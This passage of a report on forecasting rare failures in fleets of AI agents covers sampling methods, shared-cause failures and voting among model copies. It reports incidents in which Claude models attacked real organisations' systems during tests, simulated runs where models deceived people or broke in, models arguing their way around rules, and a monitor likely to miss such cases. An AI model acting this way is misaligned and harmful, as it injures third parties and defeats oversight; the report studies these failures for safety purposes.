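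A tenfold error is large for an operator, because a forecast of one incident every five days could mean one every 12 hours or one every 50 days. But the method can still give a forecast from a feasible test. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to 1,000-fold, so about 73,000 measured tasks might support a forecast for a year of the example fleet's work. The rule of three needs 219 million tasks without a failure to support a claim of one incident a year.

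The method can fail for several reasons. With only ten scores, one unusual query can tilt the line. A small test may contain no queries from the extreme end, and the line then describes the wrong part of the distribution. Most importantly, Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or an operator gives the model new work. They also did not test long agent tasks, in which one failure can depend on hundreds of earlier steps.

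Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes many samples, so in most of their experiments Jones and colleagues used one fixed harmful answer as a proxy for all harmful answers. Angell and colleagues avoid this by using importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of a failure. A hundred such answers in 500 samples would give an estimated failure rate of one in 5,000 for the original model.

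This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Estimates from 30% of their reworded requests also predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, though, because both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on an AI judge that can miss harmful answers. So far it covers only single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying, which leaves out most agents.

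### Anthropic's reviews of its own tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published counts that show how much an estimated failure rate depends on the denominator. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. In these tests, a model tries to retrieve hidden information from a target in a fictional scenario. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in one partner's tests had given them access.

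Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. In four of those six, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company during the same test, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

The search had missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August Anthropic found a seventh run among them, which brought the number of incidents to four. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. In September Anthropic reported that the larger search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four came from the same partner's misconfigured tests.

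Anthropic also simulated the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

| Failures | Denominator | Rate | The same rate in the example fleet |
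|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | 1 in 23,500 | 8.5 a day |
| 7 | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 1.3 million | one every 6.6 days |
| 7 | 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million | one every 11 months |
| about 123 | 150 simulated runs with Mythos 5 | 82% | 164,000 a day |

The highest rate is about 56 million times the lowest. Random error explains almost none of this difference. If the six runs in the first review were independent, the 95% interval would be about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, which is only a factor of six.

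The rates differ because they measure failure under different conditions. The overall rate is the probability that the dangerous conditions arise, multiplied by the probability of failure once they do. The rate across the 481 million transcripts is lower because in a vast number of them the model had no internet access and no reason to attack anything, which made this failure almost impossible. The 141,006 runs were cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The simulation deliberately created the dangerous conditions every time, so its 82% estimates only the probability of failure once they exist.

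To predict failures in a new deployment, an operator would need to know how often those conditions occur there. Anthropic does not know how often they occur in real use, and it has not published the number of test runs in which the internet was open, which would be the most useful denominator for the original incidents. Each of the seven runs also involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so counting one as equal to a short training exercise understates the run's exposure.

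The failures were not independent either. Four of the seven happened in the same test, and all seven were triggered by mistakes in one partner's set-up. The whole search may therefore provide only one event for estimating how often such mistakes occur.

The incident count is uncertain too, since the first review missed an incident. The larger search found all four known cases, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search, so they were not a random sample of all such incidents. Even if they had been, finding four out of four would only show with 95% confidence that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. Anthropic later tried one of its standard monitors on the transcripts and concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

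### The revised explanation and the limits of the simulation

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes. It had told Claude that the internet was unavailable, and Claude appeared to believe that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, despite considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that the models were reckless about possible harm.

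The new explanation comes partly from experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger evidence that the surroundings were real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour until it was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. It acted against the real system in about 69% of unmodified restarts, and in 67% when researchers added a record showing that the company was genuine. The rate fell to 23% when they added a notice on the company's system prohibiting access, and to zero when the operator's instructions prohibited it. A test that omitted that instruction would therefore give a very different failure rate from one that included it.

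Restarts also weakened the most encouraging result from July. An internal research model had stopped its attack after it identified its target as real, and Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers restarted that model from the same moment, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original run had been lucky.

The revised explanation matters for forecasting because a tendency in the model's weights is present in every copy and can reappear under similar conditions. If the open connection were the whole cause, closing it would bring the failure rate to zero. Anthropic found some evidence of such a tendency outside cybersecurity. In simulated coding tasks that the model could not complete within its boundaries, Mythos 5 tried to cross them in about 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Still, Anthropic believes that proper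 isolation would have prevented the original incidents, and that such behaviour is unlikely unless someone has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

With 150 runs, the random error on Anthropic's 82% figure is only about six percentage points, but that applies only to this particular simulation. An automated auditor ran it and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake in its stated reasoning. The simulation therefore cannot show how often the models would do the same things in a real system.

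The fall from 82% to about 30% may also be only a return to roughly the level of earlier models, since Mythos 5 was an outlier. In the same simulation, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in 21% and 22% of runs, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem, because their operational profile did not include any task that both gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no permitted solution.

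Developers can also count a milder, more common form of a failure and hope that the severe form rises and falls with it. Anthropic found mild biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a rule and then argues its way around it, in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. The mild form was frequent enough to measure precisely, but it did not track the severe form well. Late in training, it appeared in 2.5% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 2.0% for Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 behaved far worse in the simulation. The two models had trained on different mixes of tasks, so these percentages may not be comparable.

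## How shared causes make copies fail together

All seven Claude test runs that reached real systems did so because of one partner's misconfiguration. Copies of one model can share a cause of failure in at least six ways.

### What the copies have in common

The table gives an invented example of each for the shop's 500 refund agents.

| Shared cause | Example | Would agents on a different model avoid it? |
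|---|---|---|
| Weights and training | Every copy misreads the same unusual receipt layout | Perhaps, unless their training left the same gap |
| Prompt template | The instructions do not cover refunds on gift cards | Probably not |
| Tools and credentials | The password for the payment system expires | No |
| Common service | The order database returns yesterday's records | No |
| Simultaneous update | New instructions with a mistake in them reach all 500 agents at noon | Probably not |
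| Outside event | A bank changes the format of its statements overnight | Perhaps |

Shared weights, instructions and permissions give all the copies the same weakness, which may go unnoticed for years. Shared services, updates and outside events can expose that weakness in every copy at once. A fleet-wide failure often requires both a common weakness and a common trigger. When the shop's database changed its date format, all the agents encountered the new format on the same night and halted because none of them could handle it.

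Mixing models removes only some of these causes. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* that agents built on different models typically still share a prompt template, a source of evidence and overlapping training data. They also note that extra copies of the last agent in a chain cannot correct a mistake that every copy receives from the agent before it.

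The method for calculating the chance that copies fail together depends on whether they receive the same input or work on different tasks but encounter the same trigger.

### Copies that receive the same input

The shop's three checkers all read the same refund request. Copies also receive the same input when an operator hands a failed task to a second copy.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied a method in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. They worked out how often two such programs fail together on one input. They showed that the programs generally would not fail independently, contrary to what engineers had hoped, even if the teams had no influence on each other.

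Let q(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x. For Eckhardt and Lee, this is the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on x. The same mathematics applies to copies of one AI model, where q(x) is the chance that a single copy fails on x and the randomness comes from sampling instead of the choice of programmer.

If X is an input drawn at random from the operational profile, one copy fails with probability E[q(X)], the average of q over all inputs. On a particular input x, the two copies make separate random draws, so both fail with probability q(x) × q(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

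P(both fail) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

where Var(q) is the variance of q, a measure of how much it differs between inputs. The term (E[q])² is what independence would predict. A variance cannot be negative, so the copies fail together at least as often as independent ones would, and more often unless every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Neither coin affects the other, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

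The effect is much larger when a few inputs are very hard. Suppose 1% of inputs defeat a copy with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.001. The average failure probability is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999

or almost exactly 1%. The probability that two copies both fail is

0.01 × 0.81 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0081

A single copy fails on an input with probability 0.00999, and two copies both fail on it with probability 0.0081, about 81 times the 0.0001 that independence would predict. When the first copy fails, the second therefore fails on the same input 81% of the time (0.0081 / 0.00999), so retrying failed tasks on a second copy would rescue only 19% of them. If the second copy fails too, a third has only a 10% chance of success.

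When the first copy fails, the chance that the input is a hard one rises from 1% to 90%, because hard inputs account for 0.009 of the total failure probability of 0.00999. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the result in the same way. Someone who already knew the input would learn nothing about the second copy from the first one's failure.

A low failure rate therefore does not make copies independent. If a copy had a 1% chance of failing on every input, the average would be the same as in the example, but a second copy would fail on only 1% of the inputs where the first failed. If copies always gave identical answers to identical inputs, q would be 0 or 1 for every input, and the second copy would fail whenever the first did. Real copies fall between these two extremes because their output is partly random.

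### How much a majority vote can gain

Three copies that vote give the wrong result if at least two fail. On the hard inputs in the example, that happens 97% of the time, compared with 90% for one copy. On the easy inputs, the vote almost never fails. Overall, voting reduces the failure probability only from 0.999% to 0.972%, and with very many copies it would rise to 1%. Eckhardt and Lee prove that as the number of voters grows, the failure probability approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of the programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail.

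Their theory also shows that a majority vote is at least as reliable, on average, as one program if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. But voting can still help far less than it would if programs failed independently. In one of their invented examples, no program fails on 98.98% of inputs, and only 10% of programs fail on even the hardest inputs. A single program fails on about one input in 5,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would reduce that rate by more than five orders of magnitude. With this mild variation in difficulty, the vote reduces it by about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed with independent failures.

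Giving the copies slightly different inputs is a partial remedy. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy allowed the system to survive 82% of software failures, because many of them happened only in particular internal states that the two machines did not reach at the same time. In an experiment they also cite, researchers slightly altered inputs that had caused failures and tried them again. Depending on the fault, the altered inputs failed between 0% and 99% of the time.

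This could work for language models too, because rewording a request can change a model's chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. But the wide range in that experiment suggests the benefit depends on the fault, which the operator usually doesn't know in advance.

### What changes if the designs differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. For AI, the equivalent would be two different models, A and B, with failure probabilities qA(x) and qB(x) on input x. The chance that both fail is then

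E[qA qB] = E[qA] E[qB] + Cov(qA, qB)

For two different models, the covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the models tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. In this theory, different models can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but copies of one model cannot.

Suppose model B has the same failure pattern as model A, the model in the example, but its hard 1% of inputs are all different from A's. B then fails on only 0.19% of the inputs where A fails, compared with 1% of all inputs. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, B fails on 41% of the inputs where A fails.

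Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. When Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from experimental data, it was positive for programs written in the ordinary way and negative only in a rather contrived experiment where researchers had planted the errors.

If B is much less reliable than A, a second copy of A may be a better partner for A, because B's extra failures can outweigh the benefit of having different hard inputs. Littlewood and colleagues add that diversity can even make a two-out-of-three vote less reliable.

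### Copies on different tasks that meet one trigger

Copies in a fleet share conditions at a particular time, such as an outage or a faulty update. Most of them work on different tasks, so there is no single input x on which they all succeed or fail.

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to represent failures from shared causes. It divides one agent's failure rate r into a part βr that comes from shared causes and a part (1 − β)r that affects only that agent. In the basic version, a shared cause makes every agent fail, so a fleet of N agents has fleet-wide failures at the rate βr and isolated failures at the rate N(1 − β)r.

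Even a small β, the fraction of each copy's failures that all copies share, can cancel much of the benefit of redundancy. If three copies each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, their majority vote is wrong on about 0.03% of inputs. With a β of 0.1, it is wrong on 0.12%, mostly because of the shared failures.

The Marshall-Olkin shock model describes the same process in time. A component fails when the first shock that can reach it arrives. Two components might each have their own source of shocks, which arrive at rate a, and share a third source, whose shocks arrive at rate c and hit both. *Reliability*, an online mathematics text, shows that each component then fails at rate a + c, and that the first failure of either occurs at rate 2a + c.

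Suppose each component's total failure rate r = a + c stays fixed, where c is the part due to shared causes. The rate of first failures is then 2r − c for two components and Nr − (N − 1)c for N components, so a larger c means a longer average wait for the first failure.

A full model would also include shocks that reach only some of the copies, such as the copies with access to a particular tool. *Exogenous shock models* (2018) gives 2ᵈ − 1 possible shocks for d components, one for every group that could fail together. That is seven for three copies and 1,023 for ten. For 10,000 copies the number has more than 3,000 digits, so nobody could estimate a rate for each shock.

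Engineers use simplified models of the shocks that make components fail. The beta-factor model includes only shocks that hit one component or all of them. In the binomial failure rate model, a shock reaches every component and makes each one fail with the same probability. The binomial model suits a fleet of agents fairly well, since different tasks and random sampling will usually let some copies keep working.

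### How nuclear engineers estimate shared failures

Nuclear plants have backup pumps, valves and generators, and engineers have counted for decades how often the backups fail together. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how analysts identify common-cause events among equipment failures and classify them in a database, which Idaho National Laboratory helps maintain.

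*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two organisations use these counts. For a group of m components, the alpha factor αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k of them fail. If 1,000 failure events among paired pumps include 11 that disabled both, α₂ is 1.1%. The analysts combine the counts for each type of equipment with a prior estimate based on broader data, because most types have few shared failures.

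For one kind of failure in paired motor-driven pumps, α₂, the fraction of failure events that disable both pumps, is 1.07%. Each pump fails in all of these events but in only about half of the others, so about 2% of an individual pump's failures are shared with the other pump.

α₂ depends heavily on the cause of the failure. It is 3.47% for causes in the pumps' surroundings, such as heat, smoke or debris, 1.94% for human error, and 1.52% for errors in design, manufacture or installation. Using one average for all causes would understate the risk from the surroundings by a factor of three.

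Good data are scarce even here. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events at US plants between 1997 and 2001 but only 13 between 2017 and 2020, and they warn that this decline is making the parameters harder to estimate. Scarcity was already a problem in 1988, when Kelly and Hemphill's *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* used simulated sparse data to compare several estimators, including those for the beta-factor and binomial failure rate models.

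British practice relies more on judgement. Rowlands and El-Shanawany, in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, report that analysts of Britain's gas-cooled reactors normally use the Unified Partial Method, in which an assessor scores how well a system is protected against shared causes. The scores determine the system's beta factor.

AI has no comparable source of estimates. Tunctürk and colleagues applied a beta factor to three agents that read chemical hazard records, but could not measure it, so they tried values from 0 to 1. To estimate the factor from experience, an operator would need to know how many copies met each harmful condition and how many failed. The operator would also need to see enough of these events before the next model replaced the current one, whereas a pump design can stay in service for decades. Nuclear estimates usually concern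 groups of a few components, and there is no good reason to assume they extend to 10,000 copies.

Ma and colleagues report that Idaho National Laboratory is still studying whether operating experience can supply parameters for digital control systems in nuclear plants. They distinguish the failure of identical software in several backup channels from the failure of one digital system on which many machines depend, and say analysts should represent the second explicitly as a known dependency. An operator of agents could treat a shared database the same way. The operator can measure how often the database fails, which is easier than estimating how often an unknown weakness in the weights will cause failures.

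### The example with a shared trigger

With independent failures, the example fleet of 10,000 agents has its first incident after five days on average.

Now suppose every failure comes from a shared trigger. Each agent does one task per round, so there are 20 rounds a day. The trigger occurs in one round in 800,000, and when it does, each copy fails with probability 0.8. Each task's chance of failure is 0.8/800,000, which is still one in a million, so testing one agent at a time would give the same result as before.

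The fleet takes 40,000 days to complete 800,000 rounds, so the first incident comes after about 110 years on average. When it comes, about 8,000 agents fail at once. The chance of such an incident is 0.9% in any one year and 8.7% in any ten years.

If the operator doubles the fleet to 20,000 agents, independent failures happen twice as often. The trigger still occurs about once in 110 years, but it now makes 16,000 agents fail.

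A real fleet would probably have both kinds of failure. The next table keeps the average at one failure in a million tasks and varies β, the fraction of failures that the trigger causes.

| β | Isolated incidents a year | Mean wait for the first incident | Mean wait for a fleet-wide failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 5 days | never |
| 0.1 | 66 | 5.6 days | 1,100 years |
| 0.5 | 37 | 10 days | 219 years |
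| 0.9 | 7 | 50 days | 122 years |
| 1 | 0 | 110 years | 110 years |

The wait for the first incident hardly changes until almost all the failures are shared. An operator whose first incident comes in the second week might have a fleet where half of all expected failures will come from a single bad round, or one where none will.

### Why dependence delays the first incident and enlarges it

The trade-off between frequency and size does not depend on the numbers in this example. If every task fails with probability p, we call the failures positively dependent when a run of successes never raises the next task's chance of failure above p. Failures caused by the trigger meet this condition because each success in a round makes it less likely that the trigger has occurred.

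The probability that the first n tasks all succeed is the chance that the first succeeds, multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Each of these n factors is at least 1 − p, so

P(no failure in n tasks) ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ

The right-hand side is the probability for independent tasks. At any time, the fleet is at least as likely to have avoided an incident as a fleet with the same failure rate whose tasks fail independently. Its mean wait for the first incident is therefore at least as long.

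The size of an incident follows from the average. In a round of N tasks, the expected number of failures is Np, and

Np = (chance that the round has an incident) × (average number of failures when it does)

With p fixed, the expected number of failures per round, Np, is the same whether or not copies fail together. If dependence makes incidents 100 times rarer, each must involve 100 times as many failures on average. In the example fleet, Np is 0.01. When failures are independent, about one round in 100 has an incident, nearly always with one failure. With the trigger, incidents happen in only one round in 800,000, but each involves 8,000 failures.

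The result applies only if the average failure rate stays the same. A new shared service can add failures of its own, and the first incident may then be earlier as well as larger.

### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

Suppose the example fleet completes its first year, or 73 million tasks, without an incident. If copies failed independently at a rate of one in a million tasks, the expected number of incidents would be 73, and the chance of having none would be far below one in a billion billion. The operator can therefore safely reject independent failures at that rate. But if all the failures came from the trigger, the chance of a year without incidents would be 99.1%, so the clean record is very little evidence that the trigger doesn't exist.

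By the rule of three, a year without incidents gives a 95% upper bound of about three incidents a year, whatever their size. That bound corresponds to about three failures a year if each incident causes one failure, but about 24,000 if each causes 8,000.

Running more copies does not solve this. A fleet of 20,000 agents provides twice as much evidence about isolated failures in a year as one of 10,000, but it still covers only one year of outages, updates and outside events. With the trigger, the correlation between two copies' failures in the same round is 0.8. The formula for repeated runs of one task then implies that the year's 73 million tasks provide only as much evidence as about 9,100 independent ones.

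A long record of isolated incidents can mislead an operator even more. If β is 0.5, the fleet has about 365 isolated incidents in ten years and a 95% chance of no fleet-wide failure. The incidents arrive at random, a week or two apart, just as independent failures would. Yet ten years without a fleet-wide failure are compatible with an underlying rate of up to three per decade, which would average 2,400 failures of individual copies a year, 66 times the recorded rate.

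Incidents in which only a few copies fail together are better evidence. Of the 405 common-cause events Ma and colleagues count between 1997 and 2020, only 69 were complete failures of a group. The others helped engineers estimate how strongly the components were linked without waiting for a whole group to fail. After each failure, an operator of agents could similarly check how many other copies had met the same condition and how many of those had also failed.

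Tests can also create a suspected trigger on purpose, as Anthropic's simulation did, but they cover only triggers that someone has thought of.

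## Measured joint failures, and what voting among copies achieves

Joint failure is easiest to measure when several agents receive the same input, because an experimenter can count how often they fail together. The first large experiment of this kind used programs written by people.

### Programs by separate programmers

Engineers have long protected hardware by installing duplicates. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, this works because physical wear makes parts fail independently, but design faults in software may not cause independent failures. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a version of a program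 that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 of the million cases, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one case, but they did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

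The common faults appeared at both universities, so contact between classmates does not explain them. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that they also do when the angle is 180 degrees.

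Different mistakes could also cause joint failures. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, report that some programs failed together because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of their code. The same input took each program through a calculation that it got wrong.

The critics, led by Algirdas Avižienis, argued that more careful development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this by experiment. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the critics' own, which also found that the programs did not fail independently.

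Voting still helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.004% when three of the programs vote, about 18 times lower than for a single program. Based on the failure counts, the rate would have been roughly 600 times lower if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs.

### Programs by coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They used 23 models in five coding tools and asked each for a version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Among programs in the same language, the excess was much larger,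 with 17.5 times as many joint failures as expected for Python, 85 times for Rust and 155 times for Pascal.

Each of the three languages had 419 joint failures, which suggests that mostly the same inputs caused them. This would also explain why the overall excess is only 3.7-fold, because pooling the languages creates many more pairs of programs that could fail together by chance but adds hardly any new joint failures.

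Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents made this mistake in all three languages and several of the tools.

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They reasonably conclude that voting is a useful engineering strategy, but the averages overstate its benefit. One program caused 10,469 failures, more than half the total. Without it, the average for a single program is 173, so most of the vote's advantage came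 from overruling that one program. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, presumably because they contained at least two programs with the circle mistake. None of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so using Codex alone would have beaten voting, but this was known only after the test.

### Two copies of one agent

These programs came from different people or different models. Copies of one model have much more in common, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measures how often they fail together. The researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting results. They tested the agents on retail and financial tasks, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. Ordinary code, rather than another AI model, checked whether each agent had met its requirements.

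In each of the main experiment's 18,000 missions, one agent passed its work to a second. In 6,000 of them, both agents ran on Mistral Small 24B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The first agent failed on 39.4% of these 6,000 missions and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90.0%. The second agent failed 92% of the time when the first had failed and 1.4% of the time when the first had succeeded.

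In the other 12,000 missions, the second agent ran on a different model, either a smaller one from Mistral or one from Google.

| Model of the second agent | Second agent fails | Both fail, when either does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (Mistral Small 24B) | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B, also from Mistral | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B, from Google | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

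The odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. If the failures were independent, the ratio would be 1. Changing the model cut the ratio by a factor of six or seven, but even 107 is far above 1.

The researchers also predicted that a model from a different vendor would reduce the association further, but this prediction failed. The difference between 131 and 107 is within the random error. Among missions on which at least one agent failed, the share on which both failed was higher with the Google model than with Ministral 8B, because Ministral 8B is weaker and often failed alone. The researchers tried only one model from each vendor, so the result is weak evidence about vendors in general. The replacement models also differ in ability, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a different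 model from the effect of using a better or worse one. The researchers chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the data, but the measure they had originally registered was also significantly lower with Google's model than with two copies of the same model.

When one agent hands work to another, the second may fail only because it received bad work, so a joint failure does not necessarily reflect a shared weakness. The study therefore includes two smaller arrangements in which the agents received the mission separately and never saw each other's output. In one, three agents worked side by side and ordinary code combined their results. Two copies of Mistral Small both failed on about 83% of the missions on which at least one failed. No mistake could have passed between them, so most of the overlap must come from weaknesses they share. Mistakes passed from the first agent to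 the second may account for some of the difference between 83% and 90%, but the study does not measure how much.

The three-agent arrangement also provided a check on the method, because two of its agents always ran on Mistral Small while the third agent's model changed. The overlap between those two stayed between 83% and 85%, so the drop in overlap after a change of model probably did not come from some other difference between the runs.

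Mistral Small failed on more than a third of its missions, and many of those were probably too hard for any copy. The researchers also used a low temperature, which makes copies behave more alike. A stronger model fails less often, but its remaining failures may be more or less random. In one extra test, the first agent ran on Grok 4.5, which failed on 1.7% of missions, and the second ran on Mistral Small, which failed on 5.9%. Both failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. But this was a handoff between different models, so it does not show how often two copies of a strong model share a failure. Nobody has measured the overlap for failures as rare as one in a million.

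The study found almost no sign that failures bunched in time. The largest correlation between an agent's failure on one mission and its failure on the next was about 0.05. The agents failed together because they had the same mission, not because something went wrong at that moment. However, all the missions ran within about four hours on one day, so an outage or a faulty update was unlikely to occur during the study.

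### Why pairs understate large joint failures

An operator could measure the overlap for every pair of copies and still not know how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three checkers each make a mistake on 10 refunds in 100, and any two of them are both wrong on five. There are two very different ways for this to happen:

- All three are wrong on the same five refunds, and each is also wrong on five others alone. A majority vote is wrong on five.
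- The three are never all wrong together, but each pair has its own five refunds on which both are wrong. A majority vote is wrong on 15.

Both cases have the same individual failure rates and the same overlaps between pairs, but voting halves the number of mistakes in the first case and leads to more mistakes than using one checker in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for this effect in 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Chen fitted a standard statistical model (a Gaussian copula) to the measured correlations between pairs of models, and it predicted only 2.3%. With 17 such problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few errors in the answer key would also raise the measured rate, since every model would be marked wrong on those problems.

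Chen explains the excess with a model of shared shocks. Suppose a fraction π of problems defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. The chance that all m models fail is then

π + (1 − π)aᵐ

As m grows, the second term vanishes but π remains. In the Gaussian model, the predicted chance of total failure falls towards zero as models are added. The two predictions can match exactly for pairs and still differ greatly for large groups. In Chen's data, a simpler Gaussian model predicted about the right chance of joint failure for two models, but its prediction for all 67 was too low by a factor of about 2.5. Extrapolating from a test of a few copies could therefore badly underestimate the chance that thousands fail on the same input.

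The format of the questions also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. When the models chose from a list of answers, there was no question that all of them got wrong. When they had to write their own answers, there were ten. With a list, at least one model will often guess correctly. Agents rarely have a list to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably make their joint failures look rarer than they are.

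### What a vote among three achieves

If three copies each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, exactly two fail with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. A majority vote therefore fails with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 5%, that is 0.73%.

Now suppose, as in the beta-factor model, that a fraction β of each copy's failures comes from a cause that defeats all the copies at once. The shared cause occurs with probability c = βp. When it does not occur, each copy fails independently with probability q = (p − c)/(1 − c), which keeps its total failure rate at p. The vote then fails with probability

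c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³)

More copies shrink the second term but leave c unchanged. The table shows the result when each copy fails 5% of the time.

| Shared fraction β | Vote among 3 copies fails | Vote among 13 copies fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

When the overlap is as large as in the Mistral experiment, the failure rate of a vote hardly depends on the model chosen for the dependence between copies' failures. If each of the other copies fails on 90% of the inputs where one copy fails, a vote among three must fail between 0.9 and 1.1 times as often as a single copy. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives a similar illustration for its three-agent arrangement. A single copy fails on 39% of missions, and a vote among three would fail on 34% if failures were independent but on about 37% with the measured overlap.

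The example fleet of 10,000 agents has an incident every five days on average. If three copies voted on every task and failed independently, the average time between incidents would be more than 4,000 years. With a 90% overlap in their failures, it would be between 4.5 and 5.6 days, and the fleet would use three times as much computation. These figures assume that the copies only propose an action and wait for the vote. If each copy can act before the vote, each task has three chances to cause an incident.

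A vote can also end without a majority if the copies fail in different ways. The system can then stop and ask a person. Knight and Leveson count this as a failure, since the system has not produced the output it should have. Stopping makes the service less reliable but safer, and for the shop's refund checkers it is still much better than paying the wrong person.

### Voting among different models

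Using different models reduces the overlap in errors, but a vote counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong one's. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from a set of 15 models. On a hard set of questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group, and on an easier mix it was 2 points less accurate. When the models were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the single best model by about 2.7 points. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from one model.

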